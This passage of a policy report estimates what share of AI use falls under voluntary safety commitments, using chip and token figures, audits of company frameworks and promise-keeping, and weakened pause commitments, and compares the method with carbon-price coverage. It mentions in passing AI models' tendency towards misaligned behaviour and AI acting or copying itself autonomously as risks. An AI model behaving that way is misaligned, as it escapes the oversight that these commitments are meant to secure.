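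Chips offer a way around the missing disclosures. The five leading labs, all Seoul signatories, had about 6 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. If the others resembled OpenAI, which used about half of its capacity to answer requests, that leaves 3 million for serving users. Chinese companies owned just under 2 million, and perhaps 1 million of those served users. Suppose that a signatory's model needs k times as much chip time per token as a Chinese one. Then, counting only these two groups:

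coverage = (3 ÷ k) ÷ (3 ÷ k + 1) = 3 ÷ (3 + k)

This calculation does not depend on the disputed Chinese total. Coverage is 75% if signatories' tokens cost the same to produce as other developers' (k = 1), 50% if they cost three times as much (k = 3), and 25% if they cost nine times as much (k = 9). Chinese open-weight models sell for 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, so if prices were proportional to costs, k would be between 2.5 and 10, and coverage between 23% and 55%. American developers probably earn larger margins, which would make k smaller and coverage higher.

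The company disclosures, by contrast, suggest that signatories process less than half of all tokens. To reach half, they would need to process at least 180 trillion a day, about four times what the three American companies disclosed. With the higher Chinese total, they would need eleven times the disclosed amount. Search summaries, consumer chatbots and coding agents could plausibly account for a fourfold gap, but an elevenfold one is harder to believe. The most defensible range for the signatories' share is a quarter to a little over half.

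The combined coverage of the two lists depends on the share of tokens from developers on neither list. On OpenRouter, these developers had 3% of the leading models' tokens in December and at least 14% in October. If those shares hold beyond OpenRouter, the two lists together cover about 86% to 97% of tokens. Coverage could be higher, because ByteDance has a much larger share of Chinese use than of router traffic.

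This result depends on counting all of ByteDance's use under the signature of Volcano Engine, its cloud subsidiary. On the stricter reading, which covers only what Volcano Engine sells, about 85% of Doubao's tokens would count as uncommitted. Assuming that coverage on the Seoul list is 40%, the stricter reading would lower combined coverage by 18 percentage points if China's total is 500 trillion tokens, and by 51 points if it is 180 trillion. No other signature affects the token figures as much.

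Measuring by revenue gives nearly the opposite result. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. OpenAI and Anthropic are both on the Seoul list, so signatories earn at least about 91% (1 ÷ 1.1) of the eight firms' AI revenue. Heavy use can bring in little revenue. For example, the Doubao app reportedly took in less than 1 million yuan a day from its 200 million daily users, or under 0.005 yuan each.

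### China, the United States and lower-income countries

The Seoul list covers very little of China's AI use. ByteDance has at least 36% of national token use, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek compete for the rest. Zhipu and MiniMax are the best-known Seoul signatories there. If they had a tenth of the token use outside ByteDance, the Seoul list would cover at most about 6% of Chinese tokens. The Chinese list probably covers more than 90%, again assuming that ByteDance counts.

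For American companies, the best evidence comes from asking buyers. The Menlo Ventures survey described earlier implies that Chinese open-weight models received about 3.6% of spending on models. Everything else went mostly to Seoul signatories, which suggests coverage of about 96% by spending. Working backwards from the price difference gives the share of tokens:

Chinese share of tokens = (3.6 ÷ r) ÷ (3.6 ÷ r + 96.4)

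Here r is the price of a Chinese model as a fraction of the price of an American one. Chinese models have 9% of tokens if r is 0.4 and 27% if r is 0.1. Coverage on the Seoul list is then roughly 73% to 91%, far higher than American customers' traffic on OpenRouter suggests.

The survey relies on managers, who may not know which models their engineers use, or may prefer not to mention that their company relies on a Chinese model. Ramp's payment records, described earlier, don't depend on anyone's memory. But they give a share of companies, not of spending or tokens, and they miss companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

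A third method is the web-traffic panel, in which a research firm records which sites a sample of people visit, often through browser software, and scales the results up to a whole country. Unlike company announcements, a panel can compare visits to ChatGPT and DeepSeek using the same measure. It captures little activity inside phone apps and no API traffic, so it would miss most of the tokens counted above. Panels also tend to be smallest in poor countries, where the share of AI use under safety commitments is most uncertain.

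Price matters more in lower-income countries. Yang compares DeepSeek's V3.2, at $0.42 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus, at $75. A start-up with $100 could buy 1.3 million tokens from Claude or 238 million from DeepSeek. If businesses in a country split their spending equally between the two, more than 99% of the tokens would come from DeepSeek.

Consumers, however, can use both Gemini and DeepSeek through free apps. Companies on the Seoul list could therefore account for a high share of a country's users but a low share of its tokens. Google, ByteDance and OpenAI report worldwide totals, which don't show such differences. The government of Kenya or Bangladesh would learn more about its own country's coverage from a survey of a few thousand people and companies than from any of these disclosures.

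### Private servers and devices

Nobody outside a company can count the tokens processed by a model that the company runs on its own servers. Yang describes rapid growth in this kind of use among insurers, manufacturers and government bodies in China. Open licences make it possible, and distillation produces smaller models that need less hardware. Huawei's Ascend chips have also become easier to use with these models.

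The number of chips again limits how much private use of open-weight models there can have been. Subtracting the leading labs' chips and other known uses leaves roughly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and only some of these can have been running open-weight models privately. The table adds different fractions of these 6 million to the 4 million chips already assumed to be serving users, of which Seoul signatories account for 3 million.

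| Leftover chips in private use | Coverage if none run signatories' models | Coverage if 43% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| A quarter (1.5 million) | 55% | 66% |
| Half (3 million) | 43% | 61% |
| All (6 million) | 30% | 56% |

The 43% is the Seoul signatories' share of downloads. The rows give shares of the chips that serve users, not of tokens, so the 75% in the first row matches the case in which every token takes the same computing power to produce. By this calculation, private use could lower coverage a great deal but not to near zero, because signatories would still have 30% even if every leftover chip ran an uncommitted developer's model.

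Private use could account for a larger share of AI use if it is measured in tokens. A model with a tenth as many parameters needs about a tenth as many operations per token, so a private server can produce far more text with a small model than with a large one. Most of that text would come from models too weak to fall under the Seoul commitments.

The chip totals also leave out phones and laptops, which can either send AI requests to a server or run a small model themselves. ByteDance's token count should already include requests that phones and cars send to Doubao, but a model that runs entirely on a laptop leaves no record except its original download.

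## Audits of what companies promised and what they did

Assessing a company's commitment means judging its strength, which is how much the company must do to keep it, separately from its observance, which is whether the company keeps it. A company that promises to test every model and misses one in ten has broken its promise, but it has still done far more than a company that promises only to "consider" outside testing, which can keep its promise without testing anything.

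Three public audits score companies on what they promised, what they did, or both. Researchers found evidence that companies had kept about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit had a median score of 18% when graded against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A panel that graded nine companies' wider safety practices in mid-2026 gave none of them a grade above C+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their promises to pause dangerous work. In China, most signatories have disclosed something about how they carry out their commitments, but the disclosures reveal little about individual companies.

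### Promises to the White House

The 2023 commitments are older than any of the five lists. Fifteen companies made eight promises to the Biden White House that year, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. These promises are separate from the White House accord of September 2026.

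*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

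OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta followed, with scores from 80% down to 67%. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, at the time. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 4 indicators, or 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

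The promise to protect model weights had the weakest record. Eleven companies showed no evidence on any of its three indicators. The paper gives two averages for this promise, 17% and 22.9%, but only the first fits its other results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 17%

A low score here is hard to interpret, because describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the companies did not commit to publishing evidence of what they had done. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise and still scored zero.

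Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling images and sound, although only eight of the sixteen made models that produce either. A company with no such models received four points because it had nothing to label, as many as Apple earned in total. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had little choice because of how the promises were worded, since almost any step in the right direction satisfies a promise of "advancing privacy".

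### What the safety frameworks require

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI measured the strength of the Seoul signatories' promises by comparing the twelve published frameworks with established risk management in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for not mentioning a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A framework scores lower for saying that the company "may" do something than for saying that it will.

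The criteria form four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%

Cohere had the lowest score, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting promises that its competitors have already made. Companies could gain the most in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Only G42 has set up a formal management committee for AI risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Copying competitors would help less with risk analysis, where the combined framework would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

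The 54% may overstate what one company could deliver. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from outside the five leading developers. The smaller companies may have found good practices that the leaders have overlooked, but a company can also more easily promise an elaborate response to a dangerous model if it is unlikely to build one.

Some of the criteria cover promises that would let outsiders check whether a company keeps its other promises. G42 committed to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

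The standard is demanding for such a young field. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural at this stage. Cohere says its framework omits nuclear risks from AI and the risks of AI acting or copying itself autonomously because research on them is too immature and not transparent enough.

SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it judged, G42's, which came third. One of the paper's six authors was also the first author of the work that the criteria come from. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

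SaferAI scores only the text of companies' safety frameworks, so its scores leave out failures to follow them. A high score would not show that a framework works, because a company could set its danger thresholds too high or ignore them. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results.

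### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index, the fourth edition, covers much more than promises. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using company documents, news reports, safety tests and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided how much each indicator within an area should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

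On the institute's scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. A company appears to get the highest grade its score reaches, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. The Index lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another, but only the C fits the scale. Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

The Index's overall scores are a poor measure of whether companies keep their commitments, because safety frameworks are only one of the six areas it covers. It also covers military contracts, lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, an endorsement no company promised at Seoul.

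The grades for frameworks are more relevant, but they don't measure only whether companies kept their commitments. Reviewers gave the four companies with no published framework (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) some credit for signing commitments. Using these grades to discount signatures would therefore count the signatures twice.

Some of the evidence behind the grades is more useful. At Seoul, companies promised external red-teaming, but OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute found no other company that disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. Almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. xAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

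The results are also consistent with the idea that audits reward disclosure. All five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) rank above the four that did not, although Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, but safer companies may also be more willing to answer.

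Companies' own answers can be misleading too. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded, based on xAI's survey response, that xAI had "substantially implemented" its framework. By the following summer, a reviewer considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". The November record also listed a published framework for Z.ai, but neither SaferAI nor the Summer 2026 Index found one.

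### Why the scores differ

The table shows the three audits' results for companies on the Seoul or Chinese list. A dash means the audit did not score the company.

| Company | White House promises with public evidence | Strength of framework | Index, overall score | Index, framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 | C |
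| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 | C- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| IBM | 53% | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| Inflection AI | 37% | – | – | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 | D |
| Magic | – | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.87 | D- |
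| DeepSeek | – | – | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral AI | – | – | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's 83% is the share of fairly easy promises for which it had published some evidence, while its 33% measures its written framework against a demanding ideal, so the two scores are compatible. The two audits rank companies in a similar order, with Nvidia and Cohere at the bottom of the eight that appear in both.

The framework audit and the Index are less independent than they look. The Index took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Anthropic's framework earned 34% in the audit and later, after Anthropic had dropped one of its central promises, a B- in the Index. Most of that difference probably comes from the graders' standards.

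A company's ranking also depends on what the audit counts. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers evidence of safety work beyond written commitments, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

None of the auditors could inspect a company from the inside. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), an edition of an international expert report, found that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed".

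### Weaker promises to pause

A company can improve its record of keeping promises by promising less. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework that omitted those thresholds. SaferAI compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that several promises had become weaker without a clear justification.

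| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | No commitment to such tests |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Would update its safety case as threats changed | "May" update it if necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace | Threshold: substantially faster than "historical rates" |
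| Google DeepMind | Named three councils that oversee safety | Names none |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for competitors' models | May consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models |

Not every revision weakened the framework. Google DeepMind has also added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to the risks it covers.

Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pausing unilaterally if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that commitment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the new promise as one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its changes. SaferAI considers this a better way to revise a framework than changing it without explanation.

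The same reviewers found that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had also retreated. The usual argument for making a pause conditional is that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on (the weakest-link problem).

The companies still support a pause in principle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they would act only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

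One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Promises that depend on what competitors do can also weaken step by step. If each company allows its next model to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already released, the accepted risk can reach 1.63 times its starting level after ten releases (1.05^10), even though every company has kept its promise.

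These changes matter for the strictest count of companies on the Seoul list, which includes only the six whose frameworks had both thresholds and conditions for halting. The six include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so a company whose framework has such an exception is promising less than it agreed to in 2024, although it is still nominally covered.

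California's law may give companies another reason to promise less. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

### How Chinese signatories have carried out their commitments

None of the three audits scores companies on the Chinese alliance's commitments, though the Index has indicators for the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Most of the evidence on the Chinese commitments therefore comes from the state research institute that drafted them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

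In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the six commitments, according to the CAICT report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The disclosures covered 43 practices, including how companies organise their safety teams, conduct red-teaming and respond to emergencies. By then, the number of signatories had risen from 17 to 22. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, names the five newcomers as Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so Moonshot and Xiaomi had not joined.

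At least 13 of the original 17 signatories, or 76%, disclosed something, since at most five of the 18 companies that did so were newcomers. That is a higher share than the 60% of Seoul signatories with a published framework, but the documents are very different. Concordia AI found the Chinese disclosures "relatively generic", with no detailed information about individual companies.

The CAICT report gives more specific examples, though it does not state whether they were part of the July disclosures. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risk, Tencent has built a tool that finds security flaws in AI infrastructure, and iFlytek audits its code and tries to break into its own systems. These examples are evidence that the companies kept their promises on risk management and infrastructure, but they reveal little about catastrophic risks.

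Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile also helped with the report. Much of the evidence is therefore self-reported, as in the Western audits. CAICT suggests using tests in future to verify the disclosures.

CAICT and other research institutes released an updated version of the commitments in July 2025. It added a promise to take part in international discussions on AI safety and expanded the promise on frontier research to include preventing frontier risks. Concordia AI notes that the update does not define those risks. The commitments still have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt development.

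Outside observers disagree about what this shows. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the original commitments as part of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is more sceptical and points out that DeepSeek was absent from the "second round of commitments" in July 2025. One reply is that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and other companies made disclosures that month.

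The reply is convincing on the first point, since research institutes released the new text and the 22 signatories include all the original 17. The second point is harder to settle because CAICT's report counts the companies that made disclosures but doesn't name them. The answer matters for coverage because DeepSeek has the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens.

AI Frontiers also says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the commitments at Seoul have fulfilled them. That is correct about publishing a framework, but three signatories from other countries had not published one by December 2025 either, so an audit should mark all six companies down equally.

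## Adjusting coverage for strength and observance

Adjusted coverage gives each signatory only partial credit, depending on how much it promised and how much of that it did.

The five largest AI labs all belong to companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and they used about 38% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Weighting each lab by its overall score in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index lowers coverage to about 17.5%. Weighting by the strength of the labs' safety frameworks lowers it to 10%. The choice of audit changes the result more than the uncertainty about chips does. Reporting nominal coverage alongside the share that meets each of several minimum standards is therefore more informative than reporting one adjusted figure.

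### Partial credit for each company

The adjusted formula is the nominal one with a different c_i, the credit that company i receives:

adjusted coverage = Σ(w_i × c_i) ÷ Σ w_i

c_i = signed × strength × observance

"Signed" is 1 if a company is on the commitment list and 0 otherwise. Strength is the fraction of a strict standard that the company has promised to meet. Observance is the fraction of its promises that it has kept. All three lie between 0 and 1, so adjusted coverage cannot exceed nominal coverage.

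Suppose one signatory promises 90% of what the standard requires but keeps only 40% of its promises, while another promises 40% and keeps 90%. Multiplying strength by observance gives both a score of 0.36. Outside inspection might help with the company that breaks its promises, but it would not help with the one that promised little. Strength and observance are therefore worth publishing separately, alongside their product.

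### Counting one weakness twice

The formula works only if strength and observance are scored from separate evidence. Suppose a company's commitment scores 0.5 for strength and 0.8 for observance, so the company should receive a credit of 0.4. If an auditor gives a single score of 0.4 that already reflects both, multiplying it by the strength score again would wrongly reduce the credit to 0.2.

Combining the published audits can count the same evidence twice, because the Future of Life Institute's Index shares some of its evidence with the framework scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Multiplying the two scores for each of the five labs gives adjusted coverage of about 5%, but a weak framework lowers both scores. Signatures can also count twice, because signing at Seoul and signing the EU Code are both among the Index's 37 indicators.

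A cleaner combination uses the framework scores for strength and the audit of the 2023 White House promises for observance. Adjusted coverage is then 7% if xAI, which the audit did not score, gets no credit for observance, and 8% if it gets full credit. This still assumes that companies keep their Seoul promises as well as they kept the White House promises of a year earlier.

### The five largest labs

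The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of chip use at the end of 2025 with the two scores. Each share is a fraction of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running. The Index score is the lab's grade average divided by 4.3, the value of an A+.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world | Index score | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7.4% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
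| OpenAI | 1.74 | 10.9% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 9.9% | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 6.2% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| xAI | 0.64 | 4.0% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Total | 6.15 | 38.4% | | |

With the Index scores, the calculation is:

(1.19 × 0.62 + 1.74 × 0.53 + 1.58 × 0.47 + 1.00 × 0.31 + 0.64 × 0.15) ÷ 16 ≈ 17.5%

This equals the nominal 38.4% multiplied by the labs' average score of 0.46, weighted by lab size. The average differs between audits.

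| Basis for each lab's credit | Adjusted coverage |
|---|---|
| Signature only | 38% |
| White House promises with public evidence | 27–31% |
| Index, framework grade only | 18% |
| Index, overall score, December 2025 | 18% |
| Index, overall score, Summer 2026 | 17.5% |
| Framework scores | 10% |
| Framework scores × White House promises | 7–8% |

Errors in the chip estimates matter less than the choice of audit. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, Epoch's 90% intervals put the Index-weighted figure between 15% and 21%. Assuming that chips take two quarters to install instead of one raises the central figure to 22%. Changing the audit can put the figure anywhere from 10% to about 30%, before any scores are multiplied together.

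Part of that spread is reasonable, because the White House audit and the framework scores measure different things. The gap between the framework scores (10%) and the Index's framework grades (18%) is harder to justify, because both assess the same kind of document. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how strictly the graders marked.

The two editions of the Index give almost the same coverage, despite large changes in individual companies' scores. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 0.65, while Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Meta uses more chips than xAI, so its smaller rise offset much of xAI's fall.

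Adjusted coverage can also change when chips move between signatories, even though nominal coverage on the Seoul list would not. If Anthropic had already been renting xAI's Colossus 1 data centre at the end of 2025, adjusted coverage would have been almost one percentage point higher, because the chips would have moved from the lowest-scoring of the five labs to the highest-scoring.

### Grades are not quantities

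Letter grades are ordinal, so they rank companies but don't measure how far apart they are. Multiplying chips by grades assumes that the step from D to C reduces risk as much as the step from C to B, and nobody has shown that it does.

Adjusted coverage depends heavily on the spacing between scores. Squaring each Index score lowers it to 9%, while taking the square root raises it to 26%. Both changes keep the five labs in the same order, with an A+ still worth 1 and an F worth 0. Nothing in the Index justifies preferring either version to the original scores.

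Percentages from a rubric have the same problem. The framework audit scored each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Moving a criterion from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" added 25 points, while moving it from no mention to a bare mention added 10. The auditors chose those steps because they wanted to separate no mention from a bare mention, not because they had measured the effect on risk.

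The top of the scale is arbitrary too. The framework audit calls its criteria an "aspirational benchmark", and even a framework that combined the companies' best commitments would score only 54%. Treating 54% as full marks would raise adjusted coverage from 10% to 19% with no change to any framework. The Index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, so a company could keep all of them and still fall well short of an A+.

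Outsiders also cannot put an error range on the Index scores. Seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a 2.28 could reflect broad agreement or a wide split.

### Missing scores and all-or-nothing promises

Index-weighted coverage requires a score for every signatory, but the Index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed at Seoul. If each used half a million H100-equivalents for its own models, coverage would stay at 17.5% if both scored 0 and rise to 24% if both received full marks. The framework audit gave each of them 18%, close to Google DeepMind's 20%, so a reasonable guess is that their Index scores would also be similar to Google DeepMind's. Index-weighted coverage would then be about 20%.

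Partial credit makes sense for a promise to test every model, because a company can test nine-tenths of them, but not for a promise to halt development when a model becomes too dangerous, because a company either halts or doesn't. Multiplying OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents by its score of 0.53 gives 0.92 million "covered" ones, but that figure doesn't correspond to any actual group of chips.

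One way to rescue the partial credit is to treat it as the probability that a company would keep its promise. Adjusted coverage would then be the share of chips whose users could be expected, on average, to halt when necessary. But a grade is not a probability, and the average would mislead for any risk where one failure is enough. If the five Index scores were independent probabilities, the chance that all five labs kept their promises would be:

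0.62 × 0.53 × 0.47 × 0.31 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

An average score of 0.46 sounds far more reassuring, although it comes from the same five numbers.

The formula also leaves out companies that act safely without signing. Alibaba did not sign at Seoul, yet its Index score of 0.87 out of 4.3 is higher than those of two signatories, xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). The institute found that Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Removing "signed" from the formula would count this conduct, but the result would measure safety practice in general rather than the reach of voluntary commitments.

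If every chip owned by a Chinese company went to a developer with Alibaba's score, adjusted coverage would rise by only about 2 percentage points. The institute also attributes Alibaba's grade largely to Chinese regulation. Signatories' grades may likewise reflect testing that they would have done anyway or that a law required, so neither the grades nor the formula can measure how much signing improved safety.

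### Minimum standards

Using a minimum standard avoids most of the arithmetic. Only companies that meet the standard count toward coverage, and they count in full, so the result is a share of real chips. The table shows results for the five labs under several standards.

| Standard | Labs that meet it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | All five | 38% |
| Published a safety framework | All five | 38% |
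| Framework had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment (December 2025) | All but xAI | 34% |
| Index grade of C or better | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 28% |
| Index grade of C+ or better | Anthropic | 7% |
| Has such conditions for halting and has not since weakened its promise to pause | None | 0% |

The last row is 0% because xAI's framework lacked such conditions and the other four labs have since weakened their promises to pause. This may be the most relevant figure in the table for readers who care mainly about the Seoul promise to stop dangerous development, but it would be far too harsh as a measure of whether developers test their models at all.

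When a standard is based on grades, a small change in a company's score near a grade boundary can greatly change the share that meets it. OpenAI's Index score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in the summer, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. With the chip figures unchanged, the share at C+ or better fell from 18% to 7%. Google DeepMind has a C with a score of 2.01, so a fall of 0.02 would have a similar effect on the share at C or better.

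Standards taken from the text of the commitments are safer because, although people can still disagree about whether a framework contains a threshold, the answer doesn't depend on the average of seven people's grades. Choosing the standards before calculating coverage also helps, since the table contains figures that could support almost any argument. A single range of 0% to 38% is accurate but nearly useless without the standard used for each end.

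### How climate policy reports carbon pricing

Governments and researchers have faced a similar problem with carbon prices, which companies pay through taxes or tradable permits for emitting greenhouse gases. Emissions with a very low price count as covered, but the price may change little. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) therefore reports both the share of global emissions covered by direct carbon pricing, just over 29%, and the average price, nearly $21 a tonne.

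If the $21 is an average over the emissions that have a price, the average over all emissions is about $6 (0.29 × $21), which is the carbon equivalent of adjusted coverage. Our World in Data's *Carbon price vs. share of global CO₂ emissions covered* describes such a figure, an emissions-weighted price that averages the prices in each sector and for each fuel according to their shares of emissions. But a $6 average alone doesn't show whether a few emitters pay a lot or everybody pays a little.

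The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025) shows the difference by reporting the share of emissions priced above each of several levels. Its rates also include fuel taxes.

| Effective price per tonne | Share of emissions |
|---|---|
| Any price | 44% |
| Above €30 | 16% |
| €60 or more | 11% |
| €120 or more | 4% |

These thresholds work like the minimum standards for AI labs. Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions* charts similar information, ordering pricing schemes from most to least expensive and making each step as wide as the scheme's share of emissions. An AI version could start with Anthropic, with a step 7% wide, then OpenAI with 11%, and end with a long stretch of chips whose users nobody has graded.

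The definition of a carbon price affects measured coverage as much as the choice of commitment list does for AI. Excluding fuel taxes lowers the OECD's figure from 44% to almost 27%. The lower figure still isn't directly comparable with the World Bank's 29%, because it is for 2023 and covers 79 countries, which produce 82% of global emissions according to the OECD's *Carbon pricing mechanisms are evolving to meet a broader range of policy* (2025).

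The OECD also measures emissions coverage more precisely than nominal coverage measures AI. In 2023, emissions trading systems operated in 41 countries, which produced 70.5% of the emissions in its sample. Only 32% of those countries' emissions fell under a trading system, so actual coverage was about 23% (0.705 × 0.32). Counting all of their emissions would have tripled the figure. Nominal coverage is simplified in the same way, because it includes everything a Seoul signatory produces.

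Another useful practice is to separate the official carbon price from what companies pay on average. China's national trading system covered all of the country's power-sector emissions in 2023, at a permit price of about €8 a tonne. But power companies received all their permits free, so the OECD puts their average cost at €0.01 a tonne. The permit price still gave them a reason to cut emissions, because they could sell any permits they didn't need. A safety framework with a strict threshold and a broad exception similarly needs two entries, one for the rule and one for what remains after the exception. The exception may weaken the rule more than free permits weaken a carbon price, though, if it lets a company ignore the threshold whenever a competitor does.

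It is reasonable to average carbon prices over tonnes of emissions, but much less so to average safety grades over chips. A price of €60 is twice a price of €30, but a C is not twice a D in any useful sense. Tonnes of carbon dioxide also do the same damage wherever they come from, whereas one chip may be training a frontier model while another recommends videos.

The damage from emissions also adds up gradually, so an unpriced power station does not cancel out the cuts made elsewhere, whereas one uncommitted developer with a dangerous enough model could cancel out the benefit of other developers' commitments. Companies owe a carbon tax from the day it takes effect, so officials can check straight away whether they are paying. A promise to halt development requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold, and auditors cannot observe before then whether the company will keep it.
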